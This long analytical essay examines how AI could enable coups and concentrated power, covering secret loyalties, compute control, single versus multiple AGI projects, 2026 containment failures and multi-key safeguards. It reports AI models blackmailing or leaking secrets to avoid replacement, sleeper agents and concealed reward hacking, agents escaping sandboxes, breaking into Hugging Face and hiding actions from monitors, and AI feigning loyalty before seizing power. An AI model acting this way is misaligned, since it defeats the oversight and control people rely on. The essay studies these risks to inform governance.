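The most straightforward danger is an AI workforce with what Forethought calls a "singular loyalty", meaning that it puts the instructions of one person, or a very small group, above the law and everyone else's interests. This loyalty can be open, and leaders may ask for it without planning a coup. For example, a president may want agencies that carry out his policies without delay, or a general may want weapons that never question an order in battle.

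In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, an army buys robots during a crisis. The designers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority when they conflict. As a result, the robots obey some illegal orders, including ones that could help the head of state take over. Better instructions might be hard to write, because in a constitutional crisis the president and the supreme court may each claim that the law supports them, and people could give the robots false information about events.

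Governments already object to AI that can refuse them, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. Nothing suggests that the officials involved were planning a coup. But if every supplier dropped its restrictions, military AI would not refuse orders, and any remaining checks would have to come from the people giving them.

An AI workforce loyal to one leader could also help him weaken democracy gradually. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. A president with cheap AI workers could have them check every opponent's tax returns and planning permissions for mistakes while leaving his allies alone. Forethought also compares AI to oil. Governments that rely on oil revenue often become less accountable because they depend less on taxes from citizens, and taxes on AI companies might have the same effect.

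Control of compute would strengthen this kind of loyalty because every copy of a model needs chips to run. A government that allocated all AI compute could decide how many AI workers each institution had and which model they used. It could give the police as much compute as they asked for and leave the legislature's investigators with little. A licensing scheme that covered only the largest training runs would give a leader much less of this influence, because courts, parties and companies could still rent chips wherever they liked.

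AI could be at least as strong a check on a coup as people are. A model that reliably refused to help would be harder to intimidate than a conscript, because it has no family to threaten or pension to lose. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the model sometimes tried to report serious wrongdoing by its users, for instance by emailing the authorities. But leaders might not buy such a model, and they would have a good excuse not to if it reported innocent people by mistake.

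### Loyalties that nobody else knows about

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. Forethought compares such a system to a spy, who does the job well enough to be trusted while working for someone else. The system could have much wider reach than a spy in a single post, because thousands of copies of a model might work in a government, and contractors might use the same model to design weapons.

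Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to create secret loyalties. In 2025 it judged that giving a prominent model such a loyalty undetected would be very difficult, because the work would be technically demanding and colleagues would probably find out. If AI took over most AI research, there would be fewer colleagues to find out. A loyal AI workforce could then pass the loyalty on to the models it helped to build, including models that armed forces later bought.

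In 2024 Anthropic researchers published tests of "sleeper agents", models they had trained to behave normally until a particular cue appeared. The hidden behaviour survived the usual safety training. Researchers later found that fairly simple measurements of a model's internal activity could detect these particular sleeper agents, though a model designed to evade such measurements might be harder to catch.

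In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective without knowing what to look for. They trained a model to seek high scores from the system that graded its answers, even by exploiting flaws in the grading, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated it could examine the model and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find it. This suggests that questioning a model is a poor way to audit it, though four teams provide only weak statistical evidence and the hidden objective was not loyalty to a person.

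*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box audits mostly missed a hidden loyalty to a politician in small open-weight models, while checks of the training data flagged it. This result is consistent with the Marks experiment, and the case tested is closer to the danger Forethought describes.

These experiments show that people can hide objectives in a model and that the usual outside tests can miss them, but not that anyone could hide a loyalty in a frontier model from colleagues looking for it. The researchers also did not build anything like the AI that Forethought fears, which would work out how to advance its master's interests in situations nobody had foreseen. Such a broad loyalty would be more useful to a plotter, but it might also be easier to notice because it would affect the model's behaviour more often.

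Control of compute could make secret loyalties more dangerous by reducing the number of suppliers. If one project trained every advanced model in a country, a single hidden loyalty could affect the models used by the army, the tax office and the courts. Outside experts might lack the chips or the permission to test those models. Secrecy laws would make testing even harder, much as they kept critics of American nuclear policy from seeing the evidence after 1946. However, an authority that recorded large training runs might help honest inspectors find out what had gone into a model, as long as the people under suspicion did not run the authority.

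### Capabilities that only a few people can use

Forethought's remaining risk factor is exclusive access. A project might develop an AI system far better than anything available elsewhere, and a few people might keep it for themselves. They could ask it how to win over generals, where the constitution has loopholes and which rivals would be easiest to split from their allies. This risk does not depend on armies trusting AI with weapons, which might take a long time because armies are cautious buyers.

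Speed would add to the advantage. Forethought calculates that an AI system that thinks ten times as fast as a person, and works around the clock instead of eight hours a day, would do 30 days' worth of human thinking every day. A president's lawyers might spend a month preparing a challenge that his opponents could answer in a day with AI, if they were allowed to use it. However, for a given amount of compute, a project that runs its systems faster must run fewer of them.

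Superior hacking could be more dangerous than superior advice, because a small group that could break into an army's many autonomous weapons would not need to persuade any soldiers. Forethought worries that weapons designed with the help of one AI system would share weaknesses, so whoever found one flaw could use it against most of them. A group might also secretly design and build its own weapons, but that would require factories, materials and electricity, which are easier to notice than computer code.

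A small armed force can seize power if nobody opposes it. Forethought cites a 1967 coup in Dahomey, now Benin, in which 60 soldiers removed the president, and a 1981 coup in Ghana that ten soldiers carried out. In both cases, most of the army did not intervene. A group with exclusive access to AI might achieve the same thing by flooding military networks with false reports that the coup had already succeeded, since Singh models coups as a coordination game in which officers join the side they expect to win. But neither country was a stable democracy at the time. Coups in mature democracies have been rare, so officers there would probably find such reports much harder to believe.

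Governments also have a good reason to restrict access to dangerous capabilities. Hardly anyone thinks the public should have an AI system that can design a biological weapon. Plotters could therefore use a sensible safety rule to keep a system to themselves. By contrast, giving everyone access to an AI system's political advice does little harm and prevents any one faction from having the best adviser to itself.

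A group that controlled compute could widen its lead by denying other developers the chips they need to catch up and by running many more copies of its own model. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, a hundredfold advantage in training compute corresponds to a lead of about 17 months at recent rates of progress. Someone who found a way to seize power with such a system might have more than a year before anyone else had an equally good one.

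### Heads of state, officials and project leaders

Of the three kinds of people in Forethought's account, a head of state has the least need for a secret loyalty. He already has legal authority over the armed forces and much of the government, so he can ask for open obedience and call it democratic control. He may not need to overthrow anyone. In April 1992 President Alberto Fujimori of Peru closed Congress and suspended the courts with the army's help. Political scientists call this a self-coup. Powell and Thyne removed 52 such events from their list because the leader himself made the attempt, so their data leave out one of the most likely ways AI could help someone take power in a democracy.

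Government control of compute would benefit a head of state most. Under private ownership, he has to persuade or threaten companies that have their own lawyers, customers and access to the press. Once the state owns the chips, he can give orders to people he may be able to dismiss. The law could still put the chips under an independent commission, but how much that limited him would depend largely on whether he could replace its members.

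Officials and military officers have less authority than a president but may know more about what the AI systems can do. Suppose only a dozen people have clearance to use a government's best hacking system. The president may not understand what it can do, and the legislature may not know that it exists. A faction of those dozen people could use it for or against the president. The head of an agency that allocated compute might become similarly powerful, since every ministry and company would want his favour.

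The head of an AI project has no army or legal claim to rule, but he does have technical access. He can decide who works on a model, who tests it and perhaps what it learns, so his best route to power would be a model that is secretly loyal to him. State control of the chips could weaken him, because officials could inspect his project or cut off its compute. It could also strengthen him if the government merged the leading companies and put him in charge of the combined project. He and the president could then monitor each other, but they could also decide to cooperate.

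Government control of compute thus shifts some of the danger from companies to governments, and also adds to it. Taking chips away from a handful of chief executives makes it harder for any of them to build a large AI workforce of their own, but it gives that workforce to people who already command militaries.

### What a share of the world's compute might buy

A simple calculation illustrates why shares of compute matter. Assume that every owner has equally good AI, which does work in proportion to the owner's compute. If one owner has 90% of the compute, its AI can do nine times as much work as everyone else's combined. Now suppose five owners have 18% each and small owners have the remaining 10%. If one of the five tries to take over, the others together have 82% of the compute, and their AI can do about 4.6 times as much work as the plotter's.

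The others can outmatch the plotter in the second case only if they notice in time and act together. If three of the five conspired, they would have 54% of the compute, more than everyone else combined. The assumption of equally good AI matters even more, because a large enough lead in software could make up for a modest share of the chips. If the plotter's software got five times as much work out of each chip, 18% of the compute would do as much as 90% with ordinary software, slightly more than the other 82%.

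The example also leaves out people. Including them requires a guess about how much compute an AI worker would need. Forethought uses estimates of the human brain's computing power that range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 at 16-bit precision. If an AI worker also needs 10^15, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, each chip could run one AI worker at human speed. An AI worker could work all 8,760 hours of the year, whereas an average American works about 1,800.

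The world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents would then do the work of about 83 million people. The table compares the AI workforce of an owner of 90% of this compute with everyone else's AI workers plus the world's roughly 20 million human researchers. Forethought takes the 20 million figure from earlier work.

| Compute per AI worker (FLOP per second) | The 90% owner's AI, in human workers | Everyone else's AI plus human researchers | Owner's advantage |
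|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 7.5 billion | 850 million | 8.8 to 1 |
| 10^15 | 75 million | 28 million | 2.6 to 1 |
| 10^17 | 750,000 | 20 million | Outnumbered 27 to 1 |

With today's chips, then, the 90% owner might have an overwhelming advantage in research or might be badly outnumbered, depending on a quantity that nobody knows to within a factor of 10,000. But the world's AI compute has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, it would grow about a hundredfold in five years, and each row of the table would then have roughly the values that the row above it has now.

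The arithmetic holds only if AI can do a researcher's job and an owner can set every chip to the task without customers or employees noticing. It also measures power by headcount, but a side with nine times as many scientists does not automatically win. An attacker who needs to find only one weakness may have an easier job than defenders who must fix them all. Defenders may also have soldiers, aircraft and the law on their side, which chips cannot directly replace.

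No single owner has close to 90% of the world's AI compute today. The closest realistic case is the US government taking control of all the compute on American soil, about 70% of the total. Its AI workers would then outnumber everyone else's by 2.3 to one, and most of the others would be abroad. Americans who opposed the government would have almost no AI workers of their own unless it let them use its chips.

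### Whether capability would turn into power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the idea that very capable AI would make human labour unnecessary. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change societies greatly. They object to the word "superintelligence" because it conflates capability with power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). An AI system may be able to write an excellent plan for running a country but unable to make anyone carry it out. They expect people and organisations to keep control, and more and more human jobs to consist of supervising AI.

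The essay *AI as Normal Technology* also separates the stages by which a technology spreads. Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars review one another's work, summarises these as invention, innovation and diffusion. A better language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool and change how they work. In slides of the same name based on the essay, Narayanan stresses the wide gap between a model that does well in tests and a useful product. For example, American hospitals used software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer's own tests had looked good, but an independent study found that the software missed two-thirds of cases.

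If adoption is that slow, soldiers and civil servants will be able to refuse orders for a long time. The public would also see the change coming, because replacing 100,000 soldiers with robots would take years, and legislators, journalists and the soldiers themselves could object during that time. This seems to be a strong argument against the most dramatic forecasts of a loyal AI army.

An army that fears defeat can evidently adopt a new technology within three years. In Ukraine, small drones went from a minor weapon in 2022 to the cause of roughly 70% of casualties by early 2025, according to one Ukrainian lawmaker's estimate. But people still piloted most of those drones, so the war is better evidence that armies will buy cheap machines quickly than that they will let machines replace soldiers. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and might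 eventually cost less than $1. Even at that price, replacing soldiers would take a great many robots that work reliably outside a laboratory.

A plotter who controls a capable AI system still has to turn that capability into power, which is harder for some plotters than for others. The head of an AI company who wants to rule has to use the system to build an armed force from nothing. A president already has an armed force, a police service and the legal right to give orders. He needs AI only to replace the people who would refuse those orders, and he could start with a few important jobs, such as those at an election commission, which employs far fewer people than an army.

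In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* understates AI's impact, but accepts that adoption is slow where safety matters and organisations have to change. Narayanan and Kapoor restate their view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*: a long chain of causes lies between a more capable AI and its effects on society, and the benefits and risks arise when people deploy it. But an AI project can deploy a system in its own offices on the day it is ready. If the project's leaders used the system to plan a coup or break into other computers, slow adoption by everyone else would increase their advantage.

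*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticises writers who treat artificial general intelligence as a universal solvent that will dissolve human institutions. This is a useful warning about arguments in which soldiers, judges and voters disappear. Part of a ruler's power is other people's belief that they should obey. Yanayev and his colleagues lost that part of their power within three days in 1991, while they still formally commanded the army. A government that ruled through machines would depend less on that belief, but it would first have to survive the period in which it still needed people.

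### Whether plotters could control their own AI

People who seize power with the help of AI would have to trust the AI. They could check the work of a few hundred AI advisers, but not that of millions of systems more capable than themselves. They would also have got rid of many of the people who might have helped them check.

Developers do not yet have complete control even of AI systems that they built openly. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several companies in a simulated office where they had access to email. In some tests a model discovered that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Models from every developer sometimes used blackmail or leaked secrets when this seemed the only way to avoid being replaced or to achieve their goals. Anthropic had deliberately given them few other options, so the results are weak evidence of how often this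 would happen in real offices. But they suggest that an AI workforce might not always obey a group trying to seize power.

Forethought's argument partly holds despite this objection. If people learn to make AI do exactly what they want, a leader can make it loyal to himself. If they do not, an AI system might pretend to be loyal, help a leader take power and later take it from him. A commenter on the forum version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a human coup would make the second outcome more likely, because the plotters would have to give their AI a great deal of power and could not easily use people to keep it in check.

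These dangers might therefore deter a cautious person from attempting an AI-enabled coup, but a leader who faced prison if he lost office, or who believed a rival was about to attempt a coup, might take the risk. If his AI then turned against him, that would not restore the courts and elections he had abolished.

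## Is one government project more dangerous than several private ones?

A leader would find it harder to seize power with AI if several other projects had AI about as good as his. That is a reason to keep more than one project, and today the leading ones belong to companies. But companies also concentrate power, in chief executives whom nobody elected. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, complains that a handful of companies increasingly decide who can work at the frontier. Either arrangement would give a few people a great deal of power, and the choice between them also affects the risk of accidents, theft and a reckless race with China.

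### What would change with a single project

The most careful comparison is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. They define centralising as either merging the existing Western projects or shutting down all but the leader. "Western" means American in practice, because they expect no serious contenders outside the United States and China. Either step would need a lot of help from the US government and might amount to nationalisation.

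A single project would have no American competitor to beat, so it would have less reason to skimp on safety. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit is smaller than it looks. Teams inside the project might still race one another, and regulation could slow down several companies without merging them. Competition can also make companies more careful. They look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

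The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A country with a long lead has time to stop and test its models, so an American project that pooled everyone's chips might race less. In December 2025 the five leading American developers together used 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. Based on Ho and colleagues' formula, 3.5 times the training compute gives a lead of roughly four to five months at recent rates of progress.

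Bureaucracy could easily use up those months. China might also merge its own projects, try harder to steal American models or blockade Taiwan. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it awkward to order a pause when the project got ahead. People who want AI to advance more slowly might welcome the bureaucracy, although it could slow safety work too.

A merger would give spies fewer organisations to break into, and the government would probably protect the remaining one with its best security. But some weaknesses grow with the number of employees and buildings, so a very large project could have as many of them as several small projects. It would also be a more tempting target. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project would probably do more to keep models from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and motive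 to keep trying. The government could instead require several companies to meet high security standards, though spies could then target the least secure company.

Hadshar and Davidson are most confident that centralising AI development would concentrate power, for three reasons. First, a single project would have more resources than any one company has now, and no rival with the expertise to expose its misconduct. Second, everyone else would probably have worse AI, because a monopoly has little need to sell its best systems cheaply. Third, the project would be closer to the government, because the president can give one project much more attention than each of five.

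A well-designed project could limit some of this, for example by letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But a monopoly would not need to sell good products to survive, as a company with competitors does, so it would sell them only as long as its policy required. Hadshar and Davidson had also seen no convincing plan for stopping such a project from ignoring the rules once it had become very powerful.

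### How sure they are

Their best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad", because they expect its benefits to be small and outweighed by the concentration of power. They call this guess very uncertain, but they are more certain that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good.

They also list ways they could be wrong. Only a single project might be possible to secure well enough, China may lack the chips to respond, or regulation of several companies might fail. They put the chance of doom from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) below 10%, and acknowledge that many others put it higher. If a misaligned system is likely to take over, whether the first project to build it is careful matters more than who was going to control it.

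Hadshar and Davidson think the quality of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them. A single project could be an accountable institution or a small clique close to the president, and several companies could be regulated well or badly. A government that regulates companies badly would probably run its own project badly too, so nationalisation is a poor remedy for incompetent regulation.

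Hadshar and Davidson doubt that one project will win in the end anyway, which some people give as a reason for governments to set up a good one early. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but if AI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, the market can support at least two. They suggest stopping a leader from getting too far ahead by making it sell its rivals any model that took a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.) By Ho and colleagues' formula, the rivals would then be about eight months behind.

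### The case for having fewer projects

Every extra project is another chance for something to go badly wrong. Suppose five companies each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe that nobody can contain. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%. A single project with the same 1% chance would reduce the danger by 3.9 percentage points. If permanent dictatorship would be equally bad, the single project would be safer unless it raised the yearly risk of dictatorship by more than that. With a 0.1% chance per company, the reduction would be 0.4 points, and a much smaller increase in the risk of dictatorship would cancel it.

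The calculation slightly overstates the safety advantage of a single project. If the project kept the companies' researchers and chips, it might run as many dangerous experiments as they did. Companies that use similar methods may also make the same mistakes, so five companies are not five independent chances of an accident. But the basic point holds for any accident that one careless developer could cause. Seizing power is different, because the plotter has to overcome the other developers as well as build the system.

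Companies answer to voters even less than a president does. Private ownership may also protect less against a president than it seems to. *the main impact from automated ai production concentration* points out that a highly automated company may be easier to seize, because the new owner does not need the employees' cooperation. A president could leave AI companies private until they had replaced most of their staff with AI, and then take them over.

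A single project with a safe lead could also slow down without losing customers to a competitor, but it might not choose to. The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany, and by the end of 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost all his colleagues carried on. The United States was still at war with Japan, so this is an imperfect test, but it suggests that a large government project can keep rushing after its original reason for doing so is gone.

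### The case against the One Ring

In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) compares a dominant AI project to the ring in Tolkien's novels, which lets its owner rule everyone else and corrupts whoever uses it. He calls the essay deliberately one-sided. He accepts that a single project might be unavoidable or even the best available option, but wants anyone who chooses it to feel how bad it is.

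He thinks it is wrong to gather enough power to take over the world, even with good intentions, because everyone else loses their say. People who live well only because a ruler allows it are missing something important, just as a slave with a kind master is. A company that grows rich by selling things people want does not wrong them in this way. An international coalition would be better than one country or company, but it would still need the consent of its citizens, which would be hard to get if AI were advancing quickly.

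Cotton-Barratt also has a theory of why power corrupts. People behave well partly because others reward them for it and punish them when they don't. Bad motives are hard to hide, so many people find it easier to acquire better ones. Someone with enough power no longer needs other people's approval, and stops hearing criticism because subordinates are afraid to pass it on. People willing to act unethically to gain power are also more likely to get it. The theory is plausible, but he offers little evidence for it and says he developed it partly by questioning language models about existing theories. It also applies to the head of a very rich company, though less strongly while the company has competitors.

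Cotton-Barratt would worry much less about three comparable projects than about one. The three projects would compete to sell their services, which would make everyone else more capable, and customers could demand evidence that the AI was not secretly loyal to its developer. If one project behaved badly, the others could punish it. But the projects might also collude, so he does not think three is a safe number.

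He worries most about single points of control, which can exist even when there are several AI projects. A government that allocated all AI compute would be a single point of control even if it let a dozen developers stay in business, because it could cut off any of them.

### If the first developer could rule the world

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note on what would happen if AI began to improve itself very quickly, reaches a different conclusion. The first project to build AGI would have to decide whose instructions its AI should follow, and the obvious choice would be the project's own board. If AGI soon led to superintelligence, the board might be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries and prevent anyone else from catching up. The board would then be a de facto world government, whether or not anyone had planned it.

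The note argues that governments should lead such a project. Corporate boards were designed to run businesses and are untested at governing countries. A chief executive whose AI obeyed him could outwit his board or ignore it. Even if the board kept control, it would answer to a few large shareholders. Democratic governments have more experience of political power and a better claim to it.

A private company is also the developer least likely to rule the world, because its own government has an army and can take over the company. Forethought treats this as another reason to start with a government project, since otherwise the government would probably seize the company in a hurry and exclude its allies.

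A project run by several governments would be better than one run by a single government, since the other members could resist if one became authoritarian. The note argues that a coalition of democracies would be better than a project that includes every country. The United States would be unlikely to give up enough power for a global democracy to work. Also, in a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition. The coalition would be temporary, and countries outside it would receive large benefits and assurances about their independence.

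The note also argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while including all eight billion adds only one or two more. This way of counting makes leaving out most of the world look unimportant, though it would probably matter to the people left out, most of whom live in Asia and Africa. The note claims only that the possibility of an accidental world government is one reason to prefer a coalition, not that a coalition would be best overall.

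### Why a concern about power leads to both answers

Hadshar and Davidson ask how many projects there should be, and assume that several could keep one another in check. *AGI and World Government* starts from the possibility that one project will get so far ahead that the others no longer matter. In that case, having several private projects would only leave it to chance which chief executive ended up ruling.

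The disagreement therefore depends on how fast AI would improve itself. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead. At the current pace, its rivals can probably still defend themselves. But if AI sped up the leader's progress tenfold before anyone else's, the leader could make two and a half years' worth of progress in those three months. Its rivals might catch up later, but the leader might stop them first.

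Both analyses nevertheless favour having several people or institutions that can say no. Competitors provide that check when there are several companies, and other governments provide it in a coalition, but a project under a single government has neither. *AGI and World Government* would still prefer a single-government project to a private one about to rule the world, while Hadshar and Davidson would probably prefer several regulated companies.

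### Whether companies restrained themselves in 2026

Hadshar and Davidson's case for several projects depends on competition and regulation keeping companies careful, and events in 2026 gave reason to doubt both. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

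The damage was small, but OpenAI had failed to contain its own systems. METR's findings do not prove that competition caused the failure. A government laboratory could have made the same mistakes, and the public might have learnt less about them. In December 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's plant at Hanford, in Washington state, deliberately released radioactive iodine in an experiment, and people who lived nearby did not find out until 1986.

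In the same month as the attack, AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow the automation of AI research. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,171 signatures and says that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies had to slow down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

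Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei warned that some of the coordination was "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because antitrust law usually bars competitors from agreeing to limit output.

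*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit evaluators too, a good example of competition making companies more careful. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Elon Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that Musk wrote only that Amodei was right. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles.

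OpenAI stopped training its most capable models later that month, after one of them exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which the company says it has fixed.

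METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published a separate review on 22 October. They had found a weakness that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, and had not verified OpenAI's fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. By late November it had released new versions of its Astra and Sol models, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*.

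Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, postponing the pre-training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. It said it would wait longer if it was still dissatisfied then. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make later models more capable. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller experiments continue, though the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to work such as security and monitoring.

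The delay came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, following a sale that raised $81.3 billion. Investors do not seem to have minded, since the shares were up about 8% that day, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). But in September Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research, and even one year would take almost nine delays of six weeks.

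Not everyone slowed down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei's plan, counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. The releases illustrate how a company that waits could fall behind, particularly as Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. They do not prove that Google ignored the calls for restraint, because it may have trained the models before those calls were made.

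### Why the companies are asking for a law

By the end of November, the companies themselves were saying that voluntary restraint was not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block dangerous training runs or releases. He still considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

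Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. OpenAI said that its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and asked for common standards so that careful companies would not lose out, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Without such standards, a company that would slow down if everyone did may keep going because it expects its competitors to keep going.

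The White House and leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September, but there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, because big laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small ones. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that Amodei has a plan to align AI but none to align the officials who could shut it down.

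Others think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of Amodei's proposals but doubts that required reports would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. He adds that laboratories have not given evaluators quite the access they promised, in order to protect trade secrets.

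The 2026 record suggests that companies will stop for days or weeks when they cannot contain a model or want better security. No company is yet known to have given up a large lead or stopped for a year. Hadshar and Davidson thought it "pretty feasible" to regulate the worst effects of racing, but the lack of a law so far counts against that view. The lack of a law is also a reason to doubt that a government project would be more cautious, because the same White House that has not limited how fast companies can develop AI would be in charge of the project, and it does not want to lose the country's lead over China.

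### When each arrangement is safer

Several companies are safer than one government project if they stay close enough to check one another and the government can hold them all to the same standards. They also need separate sources of chips or guaranteed fair access, because even a dozen developers offer little protection if they all depend on one official's goodwill. Having several companies also makes sense if accidents are likely to be small enough for others to notice and contain, as the Hugging Face attack was.

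A single national project is safer than several private ones if one careless developer could cause an irreversible catastrophe and the government cannot regulate or secure several developers. The project's leaders would also have to use their lead to slow development. Courts, legislators and outside experts would need enough access to discover misuse and enough power to stop it. If the president could dismiss everyone who objected, merging the companies would remove the danger of a careless competitor but make it easier for the president to misuse the technology.

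If AI improves itself so quickly that the first developer can overpower everyone else, a project run by several democracies looks better than either a single government project or several private ones. Each member would need some control over the models and chips, because otherwise the host country could ignore the other members' votes. Such a project would also take time to negotiate, and the US government rejected global control of AI in 2026.

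A government could merge several companies later if they proved too reckless, provided none had become too powerful to take over. Breaking up a monopoly would be much harder, because the people running it would have the best AI and a strong incentive to keep control. While nobody knows how fast AI will improve, the ability to change course is a reason to keep several companies under a common limit on how fast they develop it, and to agree in advance who would take control if that limit failed.

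## Can safeguards keep a controlling body from abusing its power?

Any body that took control of AI compute would probably start with a charter that sets many limits on its power. The value of each limit depends on what abuse it prevents, who enforces it, and whether the body's leaders could cancel it once they became powerful. Cancellation is the hardest problem, because capable AI could make the leaders less dependent on the judges, officials and allies who would normally enforce the limit.

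### Guardrails for a regulator

Sastry and colleagues suggest five guardrails for any government that regulates compute. It should exempt small-scale and non-AI computing and use methods that protect privacy. It should restrict compute in advance only to prevent harms too large for anyone to pay for afterwards, and leave the rest to fines and lawsuits. It should review its thresholds at least once a year. Finally, the law should limit what the regulator may demand and from whom, and should provide for public consultation, published reports, internal inspectors and appeals to the courts.

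Exempting small computers probably prevents the most everyday abuse, since a regulator can't harass people over computers outside its authority. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data centre AI chips made up about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so the exemption would cover nearly everyone. But the regulator could gradually undo the exemption by lowering the threshold at each yearly review.

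Courts, legislators and inspectors would enforce these guardrails. They could restrain an ordinary overbearing agency, but a president willing to break the law would be harder to restrain. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies, without the 30 days' notice that a 2022 law required. That September a federal judge ruled that he had acted illegally, but did not reinstate the eight who had sued. A president could remove the inspectors of an agency in charge of compute the same way.

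### Several keys to one switch

Sastry and colleagues also describe a more speculative safeguard, in which AI chips would start a very large job only after several parties had approved it with secret digital keys. These parties might include regulators, independent auditors and an international body. American nuclear weapons have locks that work on a similar principle, so that no single person can arm one.

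The difficulty is choosing how many approvals to require. As an example with invented numbers, suppose five approvers decide independently. Each has a 20% chance of approving an abusive request, because of bribery, pressure or ignorance, and a 10% chance of refusing a legitimate one. If a request needs k approvals, the chance that an abusive one passes is the sum of C(5, i) × 0.2^i × 0.8^(5 − i) for i from k to 5, where C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i approvers out of five.

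| Approvals needed | Abusive requests that pass | Legitimate requests that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 41% |

Unanimity stops almost all abuse but also blocks two-fifths of legitimate work. Requiring four out of five to agree looks like a reasonable compromise if an abusive run would be much worse than a delay.

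These results depend heavily on the approvers' independence. If a president controls three of the five, a rule that requires three approvals gives no protection against him. If the rule requires four, he needs one of the other two approvers and has a 36% chance of getting it (1 − 0.8²). If all five must approve, his chance is 4%, up from 0.03% when all five are independent. How approvers are appointed and dismissed may therefore matter more than how many of them must approve.

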